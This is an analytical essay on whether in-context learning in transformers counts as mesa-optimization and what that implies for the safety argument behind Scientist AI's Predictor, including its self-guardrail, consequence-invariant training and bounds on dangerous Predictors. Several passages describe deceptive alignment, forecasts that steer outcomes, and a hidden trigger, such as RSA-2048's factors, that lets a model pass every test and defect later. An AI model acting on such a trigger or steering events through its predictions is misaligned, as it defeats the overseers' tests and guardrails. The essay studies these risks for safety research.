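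Prediction explains several of the results better. Laskin and colleagues prompted two networks with the same histories of partly trained agents. The expert-distillation network, trained on records of experts playing steadily, roughly maintained the agents' level of play. The Algorithm Distillation network, trained on records of agents improving as they learned, improved until it was near-optimal. Both networks had the same architecture and received the same reward information, so the difference came from the training records, whose pattern each network continued.

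The Decision-Pretrained Transformer's choices differ from those that would maximize reward. In the example of the two slot machines, if only one play remains after one win on A, choosing A pays out with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reward maximizer would always choose A, since no later play could benefit from exploring. A network that matches the posterior still chooses B one time in five, which lowers the chance of a payout to about 0.61. Giving the network the number of remaining plays would not change the prediction it should make, because the training labels depend only on which machine is better.

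Llama's behaviour in the two-choice task is weak evidence that it has a lasting goal, because the prompt told it that it was "an optimal reinforcement learning agent" and should get as many points as possible. The chess results can't settle whether Leela's network has a lasting goal either, because the searches it learned to predict always aimed to win.

A commenter on *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* asks why the transformer is so bad at imitating learners' bad play if it predicts learners. The shortened histories partly explain this. The commenter also suggests that copying a good previous episode may be an easy rule to learn.

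A direct test of whether a network pursues reward or predicts the learner would need training records from agents that do not seek reward. If every recorded agent seeks reward, both possibilities lead to the same actions. An experimenter could train a transformer on Dark Room histories from two kinds of learner, one that learns to reach the rewarded square and one that learns to avoid it. In a new room, the experimenter would then show the network an avoider's history that reveals which square is rewarded. The network should go to that square if it pursues reward and stay away if it predicts the learner.

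Staying away would be the expected result, because the base objective directly favours it, so the experimenter should also intervene on the network's internals. Suppose some feature encodes how much reward a square gives, and the experimenter increases that feature's value for an ordinary square. If the network uses the feature to predict whichever learner it has inferred, the change should make the network move towards the square after a seeker's history and away from it after an avoider's. If the network pursues reward, the change should make it move towards the square in both cases.

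Demircan and colleagues ran a test close to the behavioural half of this one. They gave Llama the histories of agents that had learned to cross a small grid, then swapped the signs of all the rewards, so that reaching the goal appeared to lose a point and every other step to gain one. This harmed Llama's predictions of the agents' moves less than removing the rewards did. A model that simply favoured rewarded actions should have started to predict moves away from the goal. But they also stated in the prompt that the aim was to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so Llama could have followed that instruction and ignored the rewards.

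## Whether these learned algorithms count as mesa-optimizers

Some small transformers fit a line to the examples in their prompts in repeated steps, and others collect more reward from one episode to the next. Whether they count as mesa-optimizers depends partly on the definition. Under the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, a system must search internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, using an objective that it explicitly represents.

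### What the definition requires

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to have an explicit objective because every system does well on some objective if an observer can choose the objective after seeing what the system does. They call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize its behavioral objective. Even a bottle cap has one, because no other system does better on the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

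Read literally, though, the requirement excludes many ordinary optimization programs. Newton's iteration for 1/5 replaces a guess m with 2m − 5m². From any starting guess between 0 and 2/5, it converges to 1/5 without ever calculating how far the guess is from 1/5. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, gave a similar example and suggested a looser requirement that an inspector should be able to deduce the objective fairly directly from how the procedure works, without running it.

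A network can meet the search requirement without listing alternatives and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights, and gradient descent does this by repeatedly improving a single candidate.

### Three networks against the definition

The single linear attention layer that takes one gradient step is the weakest candidate for a mesa-optimizer. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), it multiplies the query by 0.8, but neither the weight 0.8 nor the squared error appears in the layer. The update could also equally be a partial step on the squared error, 2.5w² − 8w plus a constant, that moves w halfway from zero to the minimum, or a complete minimization of 5w² − 8w, which has its minimum at w = 0.8.

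This ambiguity disappears with several layers. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction for labelled examples, the tokens hold the errors that remain after each step. Each layer's correction depends on those errors, and the implied weight moves past 0.8 towards 1.6. Squaring the errors and adding them up would give the squared error, although no layer does this. Probes and weight comparisons suggest that trained networks do something similar.

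Such a network may also have a second inner objective. In the construction that replaces the query 3 with 3/5, most of the layers adjust a number z until 5z equals 3. This is gradient descent on 2.5z² − 3z, which does not involve the labels. Gradient descent and Newton's method both search by repeatedly improving a candidate, so the classification does not depend on which one deep networks use. A network that evaluated a formula for the answer would not be searching.

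The candidates for the transformer trained by Algorithm Distillation are ways of acting, which it tries in its environment over successive episodes, so any search runs partly outside the network. It receives rewards as input, but its rising score does not show that it represents reward as an objective. Hubinger and colleagues might still have counted it as a mesa-optimizer, since they cite RL², which was used as an approximate upper limit for Algorithm Distillation, as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

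| Network | Space of candidates | Internal search | Explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer gradient step | Only in an observer's description | A single fixed update | No |
| Multi-layer solver | Possible regression weights or predictions | Yes, by repeated correction | In part: remaining errors, but no total |
| Reward-improving transformer | Ways of acting | Not shown; trials take place in the environment | Not shown; rewards are in the input |

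Only the multi-layer solver comes close to meeting the whole definition. Its inner objective differs from its base objective, but the difference is harmless. The base objective ranks network weights by their average error over all training prompts, while the inner objective ranks regression weights by their error on one prompt. The two objectives can also favour different answers. For example, if the label noise and the prior for the true weight both have variance 1, the least-squares weight of 1.6, which minimizes the inner objective, has an expected squared error of 3.14 at x = 3, compared with 2.5 for the ridge estimate of 1.33.

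Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a mesa-optimizer is a whole network that implements some optimization process, not a separate agent inside it. A language model in which a few layers fit a regression would therefore qualify, even if those layers did not affect most of its answers. Some LessWrong commenters use the word this broadly, and one argued that every large language model since GPT-3 has been a mesa-optimizer. The term is then little help in predicting what a model will do.

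### The dispute on LessWrong

The best-known argument about whether to call these algorithms mesa-optimizers took place under the LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, which summarized von Oswald and colleagues' first paper. The post described the result as a case of mesa-optimization, like RL² and Algorithm Distillation, but as more interesting because it identified a mechanism. In the comments, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

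A commenter called nostalgebraist objected that calling these networks optimizers was vacuous. Von Oswald and colleagues' layers compute one fixed formula that happens to be the slope of a particular function. They can't work out the slope of any function they are given, so they can't be switched to a different loss. If such a program counts as an optimizer, nostalgebraist argued, then so does every program, because an observer can always find a function that is highest when the program does what it does. Nostalgebraist did accept that the layers implement gradient descent on squared error, provided this isn't taken to mean that they contain a general gradient descent method and apply it to squared error.

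Another commenter accepted the label but doubted that it mattered. A network might contain something that minimizes (x² − 2)² without being cause for alarm. The usual arguments that optimizers tend to seek power apply only when the objective scores outcomes in the world, because otherwise money or influence doesn't help the optimizer. The commenter wrote that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize. The commenter also thought that training which never evaluates the real-world consequences of different policies probably produces imitations of its data and is unlikely to be dangerous by itself.

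LawrenceC, who wrote the post, defended davidad's use of "optimizer", arguing that reserving the word for power-seeking systems would exclude the ordinary gradient descent that trains networks. He agreed that the transformers in the paper do not seek power, and thought the paper was evidence about power-seeking systems only for people who had believed neural networks could not implement any optimizer. He also found nostalgebraist's requirement of a retargetable search process sensible, and linked to that objection from his post.

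Davidad then agreed that these optimizers improve only the fit of an internal model to the data in the context. He thought the result still mattered for the debate about deceptive alignment, Hubinger and colleagues' worst case, in which a model with a different objective behaves well during training. In his view, it rebutted the argument that an internal optimization algorithm would be too inefficient, or too unnatural a structure, for training to find. It did not rebut the argument that training favours optimizers with purely epistemic objectives over ones whose objectives concern consequences. He also predicted that someone would find consequence-directed optimizers in Decision Transformers, which are trained to predict actions from records of behaviour and reward, but he knew of no such finding.

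#### How much of the efficiency argument remains

Davidad's reply is convincing for regression, but how far it extends is less clear. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that training may favour programs that steer towards a result without searching, as a thermostat does by comparing the current temperature with the desired one. Vendrov allows for exceptions in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Where there are no shortcuts, search takes little or no extra computation, and training could favour it because it is simple.

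Regression with a new weight vector in every prompt is such a domain, so the experiments fit Vendrov's exception. When Raventós and colleagues reused a small set of weight vectors, they created a shortcut, and their network memorized the vectors. Ordinary text offers many shortcuts, including repeated phrases and familiar tasks.

The architecture also makes some algorithms easier to learn than others. A feed-forward network uses each weight once per forward pass, so it has to learn every round of a loop separately. Attention makes this easier for regression because a linear attention layer already has almost the form of a gradient step on squared error. It offers no comparable advantage for searching through branching plans. Von Oswald, the paper's first author, joined the discussion and limited his claim of a mechanistic understanding to attention-only transformers and the simple problems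 in the paper.

### Can the learned algorithms be retargeted?

The data in the prompt help shape the objective, although Nostalgebraist is right that the loss is fixed. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) give the function 2.5w² − 8w, whose minimum is at 1.6. Replacing the labels with −2 and −3 gives 2.5w² + 8w, and the same layers move toward −1.6. By choosing the examples, a user can make a stack of gradient-step layers descend any upward-opening parabola that is not too steep. With a step size of 0.1, the steps diverge once the sum of the squared inputs exceeds 20. The reward-improving transformer is similarly flexible, since each new room has the reward on a different square.

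The prompt cannot change the rule that turns errors into corrections. In a gradient step, each example contributes its input multiplied by the slope of the loss at its current error. For squared error, that slope is the error itself, and starting from w = 0, the contributions of the two examples total 8. If the loss were the sum of the absolute errors, the slope would be 1 for both examples and the total would be 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. In an attention layer, changing the loss this way changes the values but not the keys or the query, so an engineer could build a similar layer for absolute error. Nostalgebraist anticipated this and replied that the new layer would again be a fixed formula for one loss.

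LawrenceC tested the requirement with a harder case, a circuit that could follow any of three losses depending on the prompt: the sum of absolute errors, the sum of squared errors, or the largest single error. For the two examples, the best weights are 1.5, 1.6 and about 1.67, so the predictions at x = 3 would be 4.5, 4.8 and 5. He asked whether this circuit would be retargetable, and whether it would count if no prompt could switch the loss but changing a parameter inside the network could. He also asked how much of a circuit an engineer can change before it becomes a different circuit. He suspected there might be no clear cutoff, as with many terms in AI alignment.

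Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer should depend on what its three modes have in common. If it contained three separate circuits and the prompt selected one, it would be three fixed programs with a switch. If all three losses used the same keys, queries and repeated updates, and only the values changed, it would have a general search procedure with a replaceable objective.

An experimenter could tell these cases apart with a fourth loss that counts underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates. Under this loss, the best weight for the two examples is 2, so the prediction at x = 3 is 6. The experimenter would overwrite the values in the circuit with the slopes of the new loss, recalculated at every layer. If the remaining layers moved the prediction towards 6, the search procedure would work independently of the three losses it had learned.

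Retargetability can also be a matter of degree. LawrenceC pointed to work by Shah and colleagues on goal misgeneralization, in which a network keeps its abilities but pursues an undesired goal. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a small amount of tuning makes it perform the task well. By that standard, von Oswald and colleagues' sequence networks were somewhat retargetable, because training a single separator token made them considerably better at regression. But that change probably affected which pairs the networks fitted, not how they scored the fit.

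Nostalgebraist noted that if a language model has to work out from the prompt which objective to optimize, a circuit with a fixed loss cannot explain how it learns. The blog post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* also asks what about next-word prediction would cause mesa-optimization.

### Mesa-induction and mesa-control

In another LessWrong exchange, the alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguished mesa-optimizers from "mere mesa-induction", the term he suggested for learned algorithms that only predict. He granted that good reasoning involves agency in principle, especially when time is limited, because the reasoner has to decide what to work out next. But evidence that a model plans ahead did not persuade him that it was more than a predictor. Claude 3.5 Haiku's early choice of a rhyme fits his view, since that kind of planning also helps with prediction.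 His correspondent accepted the new term, but regarded induction as a restricted type of optimization and supposed that Demski associated "optimizer" with agency.

"Mesa-induction" describes what an algorithm is for, whatever its steps are. The coin predictor that counts tosses and the one that climbs towards 2/3 are both doing induction. The term is therefore convenient for networks like TabPFN, whose algorithm nobody has fully identified. But calling a network a mere inducer implies that it selects its outputs only for accuracy, which assumes an answer to the safety question.

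An earlier exchange on the forum involved a similar choice of words, about a network that appeared to learn through changes in its activations. One participant thought the network was simply conditioning on its observations and had not produced a separate learning algorithm. Another replied that both descriptions were reasonable. The regression networks support that reply, since running gradient descent on a penalized squared error and computing a posterior mean can be the same calculation.

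Demski also separated two meanings of "optimization" in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try out candidates and discard the bad ones before anything depends on them, as an engineer does when comparing designs on a computer. A control process has to steer a single course of events as it happens, as a thermostat does. Demski considers both meaningful but very different, and notes that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. A controller need not represent its objective, so an observer may have to infer one, and there may be no single correct answer. He later applied the distinction to learned systems, calling the two kinds mesa-search and mesa-control.

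The multi-layer solver counts as mesa-search, because its provisional weights, 0.8 then 1.2, affect nothing outside the network and later layers can correct them. The reward-improving transformer looks more like mesa-control, because each trial is a real action that uses up one of the 20 steps in its episode. The definition of a mesa-optimizer therefore describes a harmless curve-fitter better than it describes a network that acts. A network could steer events towards a goal by control alone and not be a mesa-optimizer. Vendrov thinks training may favour control. Finding no internal search in a network would therefore be weak evidence that it has no goal.

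### Five properties behind one word

People who call a network a mesa-optimizer may mean that it improves an answer in repeated steps, represents an objective explicitly, can be retargeted, has an objective that extends to consequences, or keeps the same objective from one query to the next. Of these, the safety concern always requires an objective that extends to consequences, and its worst version also requires that objective to persist. Hubinger and colleagues come close to this view in a footnote, which says that what ultimately worries them is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

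Iteration makes a system more capable because it lets the system work out answers that training did not store. It is also common in harmless software, such as programs that calculate square roots. The number of layers limits iteration within a forward pass, but a language model that writes out its reasoning can iterate well beyond that limit by reading its own text and continuing from it. A model might compare several plans this way even if no single forward pass contained a search.

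An explicit objective mainly helps the people inspecting a system, who can read it and perhaps change it. A guided missile can follow its target using a fixed correction rule, without representing any score for its success, and this does not make it safer. Like the missile, a system can also be dangerous without being retargetable. Retargetability does make goal misgeneralization easier to picture, and it might let engineers replace a bad objective while keeping the useful search procedure.

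A "purely epistemic" objective doesn't by itself rule out optimizing for consequences, because a forecast can affect its own accuracy. Suppose people toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time whenever the published forecast for heads is 0.9, and a fair coin whenever the forecast is 0.5. Both forecasts would be correct, but the expected log loss is 0.47 bits for a forecast of 0.9 and 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5. A predictor that ranked forecasts by their eventual loss would therefore choose 0.9, which would change which coin people toss. The regression solvers instead score candidate weights against examples already in the prompt, so nothing that happens after the prediction affects the score.

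Look-ahead in Leela's chess network comes closer to selecting actions by their consequences, but those consequences are limited to positions on a chessboard. It is still unclear whether the Algorithm Distillation transformer optimizes for reward at all.

A model can keep the same objective across prompts without remembering earlier ones. A regression solver's fitted weight of 1.6 disappears when the forward pass ends, but the rule for fitting it is stored in the network's weights and runs on every prompt. An objective about the world could be stored in the same way. A model could then give a good answer during training so that a later copy with the same objective could pursue it after deployment. An objective of minimizing squared error on one prompt gives no reason to do this, because a worse fit now cannot improve the score on another prompt. But a model could also do harm without planning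 beyond its current answer, if its objective were only to influence the person reading that answer.

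## What the findings imply for the inference networks of Scientist AI

The experiments with small networks suggest an argument about Scientist AI, the planned predictor that would estimate the probability of statements and is meant to have no goals:

1. Training produces internal optimization where this lowers the loss and the network has enough layers for it.
2. Approximating a posterior over a rich set of hypotheses is a task of this kind.
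3. An inference network will therefore probably optimize internally.
4. Its inner objective will be to fit the data.
5. The optimization will therefore be harmless.

An argument from these findings to the safety of Scientist AI's inference networks has two weak points. It generalizes from regression to inference about the world, and it assumes that an optimizer is harmless if it only fits data. The formal safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't rely on either step, because it is meant to apply whether or not the Predictor contains an optimizer.

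### When a lower loss leads to an optimizer

Networks trained on regression with a new weight vector in every prompt learn to solve it in repeated steps. But training finds an internal optimizer only if gradient descent can reach it and no easier solution does as well. Raventós and colleagues' networks memorized the weight vectors when there were few of them. Dalal and colleagues' largest network never learned to recognize rotations among relabelled symbols, although this would have reduced its loss.

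Inference over rich hypotheses looks like a search problem. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare the possible theories to a landscape in which altitude is probability, and training to exploring that landscape with only an altimeter. The best theories are mountains, and training can miss one entirely if it never explores nearby. A network that improved a candidate explanation layer by layer could often give better answers than one that had to produce its explanation in a single step.

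The design moves some of this search out of the network. The 2025 proposal includes extra computation for each question, similar to the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo. In the 2026 version, a second trained model called the Explainer generates a few statements that might explain the context, such as that a sprinkler was on, if the grass is wet. The Predictor samples whether each statement is true and averages its answers over the samples, so a single forward pass has less to compute. But the Predictor's computation is still limited, so any further search that fits into its layers and improves its answers would lower the loss.

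### From regression to questions about the world

Linear regression is an unusually easy case for a learned optimizer, because the squared error has a single minimum and a linear attention layer already has almost the form of a gradient step. A probability distribution over theories about the world, by contrast, can have many separate peaks, and no standard layer resembles a step from one theory to a better one. Even TabPFN seems to classify rows partly by a vote among similar rows, and nobody has shown that language models optimize in context.

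The best evidence for generalizing to inference networks is the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela's chess network. That network learned to predict the results of searches, much as an inference network learns to predict the results of a calculation that nobody can carry out exactly. So it is plausible that a large inference network would optimize internally on some kinds of question, but the evidence is too weak to call this probable.

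Even if the Predictor did contain an inner optimizer, its objective would be harder to identify than in regression. A regression network receives its examples in the prompt, so researchers know what it should be fitting and can look for the remaining errors in its activations. The Predictor receives only a query and some context, and any information it has about its training dataset is in its weights. An optimizer inside it could search for explanations of the context, but it would have to score them with a learned estimate of how plausible they are.

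Suppose the context states that the grass is wet, and the only possible causes are rain, with probability 0.2, and a sprinkler, with probability 0.1. If each always wets the grass and they never occur together, the probability of rain is 2/3. If the network's stored score made the sprinkler four times too likely, the same search would give rain a probability of 1/3. The answer would be wrong even though the search worked correctly, as in early ascent, where networks fitted the wrong pairs well.

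An accurate Predictor would also need searches that rank options by their consequences rather than by fit, but only to predict what someone else will do. To predict a chess player's next move, it helps to compare moves by how well they lead to a win. To predict what a fraudster will write, it helps to work out which lie would succeed. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being malicious. Safety depends on how the network chooses its own answer, and it should choose by accuracy even when the calculation involves somebody else's goals.

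### Why accuracy is not automatically harmless

A network that aims at accuracy may be able to improve its score by changing what happens, as in the example where the published forecast determined which coin people tossed. Bengio and colleagues warned of this in 2025. They also described a subtler problem, in which any of several predictions would turn out correct if people heard it.

Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.1 if the published forecast of failure is below 0.5, and with probability 0.9 otherwise, because a higher forecast makes customers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be correct, and they have the same expected log loss. If a network aimed only at accuracy, an accidental feature of its weights could therefore determine which of the two it gives, and so how likely the bank is to fail.

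The 2026 design takes this choice away from the network. It treats the release of a forecast as an intervention, which is a change made to the world from outside. The Predictor learns to answer questions such as how probable failure would be if the system published 0.9. A consistent forecast is a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, y is the statement, x is the context and "do" marks the intervention. For the bank, both 0.1 and 0.9 satisfy the equation. Explicit code outside the network, called the scaffold, would then choose the safer forecast by a rule that people can audit. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest.

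This does not help if the network's inner objective is something other than accuracy, the case Hubinger and colleagues worried about. The 2026 argument addresses that case with restrictions on how engineers train the Predictor and an estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are.

### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training never selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out comparing two versions after release and keeping the one that made fewer errors, because that version might have influenced events to match its predictions. Engineers could still add those events to a later dataset as ordinary observations and train a new Predictor on that dataset. The Predictor can also still answer questions about the consequences of its own answers.

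LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. Training would reward this strategy if the training signal depended on future matches, but not if it depended only on a fixed record of past matches.

The formal definition uses symmetry. For any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. The rearrangement is a mirror image that swaps up with down. If a Predictor has this symmetry and pushes the number up at −3, it must push it down equally hard at 3. It therefore cannot steer the number towards 5 from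 every starting point, because that would require pushing up at both −3 and 3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

They require this symmetry of the training process, not of the trained Predictor, which will almost certainly make some lopsided errors. So a network could still acquire a consequence-directed objective by accident. It could also acquire one from its data, since Algorithm Distillation trained a network on fixed records and the network still learned to collect reward. Scientist AI defends against this second route by recording most text as claims. The Predictor then has to explain why someone wrote the text, and training does not reward it for continuing the text in the same spirit.

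The regression results are more reassuring. Training on regression also doesn't reward networks for the consequences of their outputs, and the inner objectives researchers have found in these networks refer only to numbers in the prompt. But the networks had no information about a world they could influence, so they could hardly have developed any other kind of objective.

### Comparing Predictors with the same loss

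The second part of the argument limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system's escape from human oversight, and the Predictor serves as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction.

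A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit above their level if it never answered. (An increase in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the log-odds by about 2.3.) Because the Predictor checks its own answers, a large increase normally requires it to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way. The argument does not cover harm from isolated, accidental errors.

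Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands with nearly the same loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the exact posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. The theorem is that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

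For instance, if in every band at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous fraction within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the same bound holds for any mixture of bands. The bound therefore holds even if training moves Predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones.

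It is hard to show that the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect R_shell to be small because coordinated errors are rare, and C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. LawZero's claim that the training "does not produce a schemer" is therefore stronger than the theorem, which only bounds a probability and depends on both expectations.

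Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to inner optimizers. Harmful answers might come from an inner optimizer, from an ordinary approximation error, or from a theory that explains the data by positing a hidden schemer. In each case, the answers would have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way, and the bound covers all such departures whatever their cause. They add that the Explainer's statements might reveal an inner optimizer, but concede that a network could hold information that never appears in those statements.

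If the loss reached exactly zero, the internal mechanism would hardly matter, because the Predictor's answers would match the posterior. The 2025 proposal describes one exception, which is a query that contradicts the system's existing knowledge. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so training does not determine the answer and a hidden optimizer could set it to any value. The proposed remedy is to avoid such queries. Even when the answers are exact, the design must still ensure that the guardrail works.

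### How rare are coordinated errors?

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gave an informal version of the rarity argument. If only one move in 100 is good, and winning a game of Go takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. This number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

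An appendix gives a geometric version. Picture a Predictor's errors on d queries as an arrow in d-dimensional space. All Predictors in a band have arrows of about the same length, and in the simplest case, which the paper calls isotropic, every direction is equally likely. Suppose harm depends on m of the dimensions, and a Predictor can be dangerous only if those m account for at least a share v of its total squared error. The paper's bound on the fraction of such Predictors is

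exp[−(d/2) D(v ‖ m/d)]

where D(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]. With 10 harmful dimensions out of 1,000, the average share is 0.01. For a threshold of 0.5, D is 0.5 log 50 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.614. Multiplying by 500 gives a bound of about e^−807.

The formula appears to contain an error. Under the exact distribution of the share, given in the same lemma, the probability is about e^−324, the same as that of getting at most four heads in 499 tosses of a fair coin. An upper bound cannot be lower than the exact value, so e^−807 must be wrong. Swapping the two arguments of D gives e^−319, which is a valid bound. The correction makes no practical difference here, since e^−319 is only about 10^−138.

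The assumption that every direction is equally likely matters far more. Errors in some directions, called flat, barely affect the loss, so Predictors in the same band can differ greatly along them. Suppose an error on any of the ten harmful queries adds only a hundredth as much to the loss as an equal error elsewhere. Squared errors on those queries are then typically 100 times as large. Their share of the total is typically about 1,000/(1,000 + 990), or 0.5, which had a probability of e^−324 when every direction was equally likely.

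Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can collapse when harmful errors align with flat directions. They also require training to give a minimum weight to safety-related queries, which protects against the simplest version of the problem but does not guarantee that every harmful combination of errors noticeably affects the loss.

### What regression networks show about rarity

Weights that solve least squares are also extremely rare among random ones. Training still produces such weights, including the simple pattern that von Oswald and colleagues found in their six-layer network, because more accurate predictions lower the loss. So a solution's rarity at initialization doesn't show that training will miss it.

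The bound allows for this by comparing only Predictors with the same loss. A network that solves least squares has a much lower loss than a random one, so training reaches it by moving to a lower loss band. The regression example is a good reply to the Go calculation alone, but it does not contradict the theorem. Bengio also said in his talk that safety depends on what training optimizes.

The example does show why R_shell is hard to estimate. Training ends in bands that random weights almost never reach, so nobody can measure the dangerous fraction there by drawing random networks.

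Regression experiments also give a reason to be cautious about C_bad, because training favours some solutions for reasons other than their loss. For example, some networks generalize when memorizing would give a lower loss, which Wurgaft and colleagues explain by a preference for less complex predictors. If dangerous Predictors were simple, this preference could raise C_bad even without any reward for consequences.

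### One altered objective and many errors

The probabilities in the chatbot and geometric examples are tiny because those examples treat errors as independent. Learned optimizers suggest an objection that Bengio and colleagues do not raise in this form. If a network answers many queries with one internal procedure, a single change to that procedure could make all the answers wrong at once.

In regression networks, flipping the sign of one scaling factor in the one-step construction spoils almost every prediction. The Predictor might also rely on a shared procedure, one that searches for ways an answer could lead to harm and scores each by its plausibility. If the scoring gave too little weight to gradual persuasion, the chatbot's guardrail would underestimate the risk in thousands of conversations.

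Suppose 1% of the Predictors in a band have this fault, and the fault makes each of the 10,000 errors 99.99% likely. Any given error still occurs in about 1% of Predictors, as in the chatbot example. But the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is at least 0.01 × 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.4%, compared with 10^−20,000 if the errors were independent.

Shared procedures would also change the geometric estimate. Its number of dimensions should then be the number of independent ways the trained networks differ, which could be far smaller than the number of queries. With 20 dimensions, two of them harmful, the harmful share is at least 0.5 in one Predictor out of 512.

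When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named a related problem, which is that he could not rule out drift during training in the meanings of the natural-language statements the Predictor uses to represent things nobody observes directly. If the meaning of "harm" drifted, it could affect every guardrail query that used the word. The 2026 paper argues that the drifted meaning would have to stay consistent with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence, and that only drift coordinated towards H would be dangerous.

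A general tendency to underestimate harm would probably appear in tests. A consequence-directed objective is harder to detect because it could produce errors only where they helped bring about H. Such an objective can be simple even if the errors it produces are complicated. In Bengio's Go example, 100 choices, each with odds of one in 100, amount to about 664 bits. A thousand games amount to 664,000 bits, but a program that plays well doesn't have to get longer as it plays more games.

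Bengio and colleagues would probably answer that R_shell is the actual fraction of dangerous Predictors, so it already includes those whose errors have a common cause. They would add that nothing in training favours the altered objective. In the 2025 proposal, they also argue that if a network is always short of computation, planning a takeover would make its other predictions less accurate.

This answer defends the theorem, but it leaves little reason to trust the tiny numbers as estimates of R_shell. Coordinated errors may also require little extra computation, because a Predictor that can forecast what schemers will do already has some ability to plan, and an altered objective could use that ability for another purpose. However, no experiment on regression or tabular networks has found a consequence-directed objective, and the objection gives no reason why training would create one. The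 objection shows only that coordinated errors could be much more common than the independent calculation suggests.

A good way to measure this would be to train thousands of small regression networks from different random seeds, choose some prompts to stand for safety queries, and count how often errors on those prompts occur together in networks with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues propose related tests, such as searching for dangerous Predictors in narrow bands, or checking whether gradients and other quantities available to the training algorithm predict which Predictors are dangerous. They note that such searches can refute a claim that R_shell is small but cannot prove it.

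### Bayesian guarantees and trained networks

An earlier online exchange about inner alignment discussed a design that keeps many models of the world, tracks the probability of each and acts only when the leading models agree. Under this rule, a deceptive model cannot cause harm by itself as long as an accurate model is among those consulted. One participant inferred that inner misalignment might disappear for a perfect Bayesian learner because its errors have mathematical bounds, which neural networks lack.

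A critic replied that engineers will always prefer something faster, such as gradient descent, which finds one model rather than maintaining a posterior over many. If a deceptive model fits the training data and is easier to find, gradient descent may settle on it even though an accurate model exists. Another participant suggested training several networks from different random starts to approximate the leading models. The critic doubted this would help, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. That similarity would also make shared errors more likely.

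Another proposal was to train a predictor on synthetic worlds drawn from a prior, much as engineers train a PFN, and to let it abstain when unsure. If the real world resembled another draw from the same prior, the network could not tell training from deployment. Good results in n synthetic worlds would then reduce the probability of failure to roughly 1/n. The critic objected that a competitive system needs real text, which contains clues about the date and how closely people are watching. A deceptive model could then wait for a sign that engineers cannot produce during training, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored.

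Scientist AI combines features from both sides of this exchange. Its target is a posterior over many theories, but one trained network approximates that posterior, using records of the real world. The 2025 proposal does penalize theories with hidden goals. Adding ten bits of instructions to a theory divides its prior probability by 1,024 (2^10). However, a total improvement of ten bits in the theory's predictions offsets this, for example 0.01 bits on each of 1,000 observations. The penalty therefore works best against goals that explain nothing in the data. It applies to the theories the network evaluates, not to the network's own weights, so it does not directly penalize an inner optimizer.

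The RSA-2048 example is a difficult case for the 2026 argument too. An error that occurs only when the factors appear in the query does not raise the loss on the training queries. The Predictor's lack of memory between queries would not prevent the error, because the factors that trigger it would be in the query itself. Bengio and colleagues could still reply that networks with such a trigger are rare among those with the same loss, and that nothing in training favours them. Tests on ordinary queries could not check that reply, since a network with the trigger would pass them all.
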